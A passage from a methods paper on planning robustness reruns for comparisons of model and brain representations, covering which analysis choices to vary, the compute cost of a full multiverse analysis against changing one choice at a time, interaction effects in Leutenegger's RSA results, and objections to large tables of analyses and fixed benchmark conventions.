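The reruns cover choices that changed, or could have changed, a conclusion in at least one earlier case. The last column shows what each rerun requires.

| Choice | Smallest useful rerun | Work required |
|---|---|---|
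| Inputs | Random halves of the inputs, and one other collection | New scores for the halves, new activations for the other collection |
| Matching positions | Interpolate the other model, or keep only one-to-one token matches | Retraining, if the study uses a shared dictionary |
| Layer | Equal relative depth as well as the best match | New scores, if all layers are on disk |
| Centring and scaling | Raw, centred and z-scored units | New scores, or retraining for a dictionary |
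| Measure | One global measure and one based on neighbours | New scores |
| Cut-offs and thresholds | Half and double the original value | New counts |

A comparison should report three controls, which are a random pairing, an untrained network on the real inputs and a second seed. For a shared dictionary, the random pairing needs no retraining, because the analyst can shuffle one model's images and recount co-firings. For a list of features, the second seed is the most important control. Thasarathan and colleagues report none of the three.

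The line of results lists the range of the score over all reruns, whether the ranking or the sign changed, and the share of discovered features that persisted. For the vision dictionary, only the effect of the test images can be filled in. Across the three image collections, reconstructing each model's activations from its own codes explained 0.69 to 0.77 of the variance for DINOv2, 0.52 to 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.45 to 0.59 for the ViT, and the ranking did not change. The share of persisting features stays blank because the paper reports only one dictionary for the three models.

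A comparison should report how many of its exclusive features recur across repeated runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran their main design on Llama and Qwen three times. Of the nine exclusive features listed for the first run, only Party alignment appeared in both of the other runs, and five appeared in at least one. Reporting "1 of 9 in both other runs, 5 of 9 in at least one" would help a reader quickly see which findings to rely on. The report should also state the matching rule, because a looser rule makes more features persist. The counts here require only that the features' descriptions name the same subject.

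### What it would cost

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose an analyst wants to test the vision dictionary with every combination of three ways of matching the grids, three layers, two kinds of scaling, two numbers of active features, two dictionary sizes and three seeds. This requires training 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 dictionaries. At three days each on a single graphics processor, that would take 648 days.

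Changing one choice at a time takes much less work. The analyst trains the original dictionary and one more for each alternative, for a total of ten dictionaries, which takes 30 days. Changing the firing threshold or the test images requires no new training, so the analyst can try many thresholds and sets of images on each dictionary. For Carp's ten steps in brain imaging, the same approach would need 16 analyses instead of 6,912.

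Testing a choice that only requires recomputing scores takes little compute if the activations are still on disk. At two bytes per number, one layer's patch activations for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images take about 15 gigabytes for a model of width 768 with a 14 by 14 grid. The 100 million activations that Jiralerspong and Bricken used take about 0.8 terabytes per model, so a language model study may have to store only a sample. In either case, the analyst should save what identifies each row, such as the image and patch or the text and token, because applying new filters and groupings requires it.

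Changing one choice at a time can miss large effects that two choices have only in combination. Leutenegger's results on the Natural Scenes Dataset show this clearly. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's, using correlation distance and responses to single presentations.

| | Network units z-scored | Network units raw |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels z-scored within each session | −0.016 | −0.012 |
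| Voxels not normalised | −0.004 | +0.116 |

An analyst who starts in the top left corner and changes only the units gets a difference of −0.012. Changing only the voxels gives −0.004. The trained network still comes out ahead in both cases, and if the two small shifts simply added, making both changes would give a difference of about zero. Making both changes gives +0.116, so changing one choice at a time from that starting point would have missed the reversal.

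A practical plan is to change each choice alone and then test a few combinations. The combinations that deserve priority are those of settings that moved the result furthest in the same direction, and those of choices that affect the same property of the data, even if neither had much effect alone. In Leutenegger's case, both choices determined whether a profile shared by all images stayed in the patterns, which would have been a reason to test them together. For the vision dictionary, four such combinations would add 12 days to the 30.

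An analyst who can do more runs can test every pair of choices. With seven choices of two options each, this takes 29 runs, compared with eight for changing one choice at a time and 128 for testing all combinations.

### Objections

A multiverse analysis treats all its analyses as correct, an assumption that *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* makes explicit, but often they aren't equally good. For example, z-scoring voxels over a whole experiment fails to remove the shared profile when all the images come from one session. An analyst with a reason to reject an option should leave it out and record why, preferably before seeing its result. Leutenegger makes a related point in defence of single analyses, arguing that if a ranking changes across defensible analyses, the choice of analysis matters, but none of them is invalid for that reason.

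The number of analyses on each side doesn't settle the question either. Leutenegger's 28 analyses are strongly dependent because they share the same images and networks, and Leutenegger treats the counts as descriptive only.

A large table can also hide the one good analysis or make a fragile result look robust. Suppose two choices matter, with two options each, and the conclusion reverses in one of the four combinations. Adding five more two-option choices that make no difference turns this into 128 analyses, of which 96 support the conclusion. That looks more impressive than three out of four but adds no evidence about the two choices that matter. It is better to name one main analysis in advance, report it first and arrange the rest by the choices that changed the result.

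Specifying the analysis in advance has limits, because the results may not fit the plan. Leutenegger had written rules for interpreting each step, but no rule covered the pattern found in two of the steps. Leutenegger reported this instead of adding rules afterwards. Khaous and Wisniewski discovered late that their group of self-supervised models included two supervised ones. They kept the group as registered and reported how much its membership affected the results.

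Fixing one convention for everyone, as benchmarks do, makes scores comparable across papers and prevents authors from choosing the most flattering analysis, but the same step can affect models differently. Dropping the first token removed the dominant direction in Llama and left it almost untouched in Qwen, so a benchmark that required this step would compare a corrected model with an uncorrected one. If the convention is wrong, every paper that follows it will make the same mistake, and the papers' agreement will look like replication.

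Leutenegger suggests that benchmarks comparing networks with brains keep one fixed procedure for the official score, but also publish two extra rankings of the leading models, one with voxels normalised within each session and one with the network's units centred. The fixed procedure keeps old and new scores comparable, and the extra rankings let readers check whether the order of the top models depends on these preprocessing choices. If the benchmark has kept the activations and the original brain responses, it only has to recompute the scores to produce both rankings.
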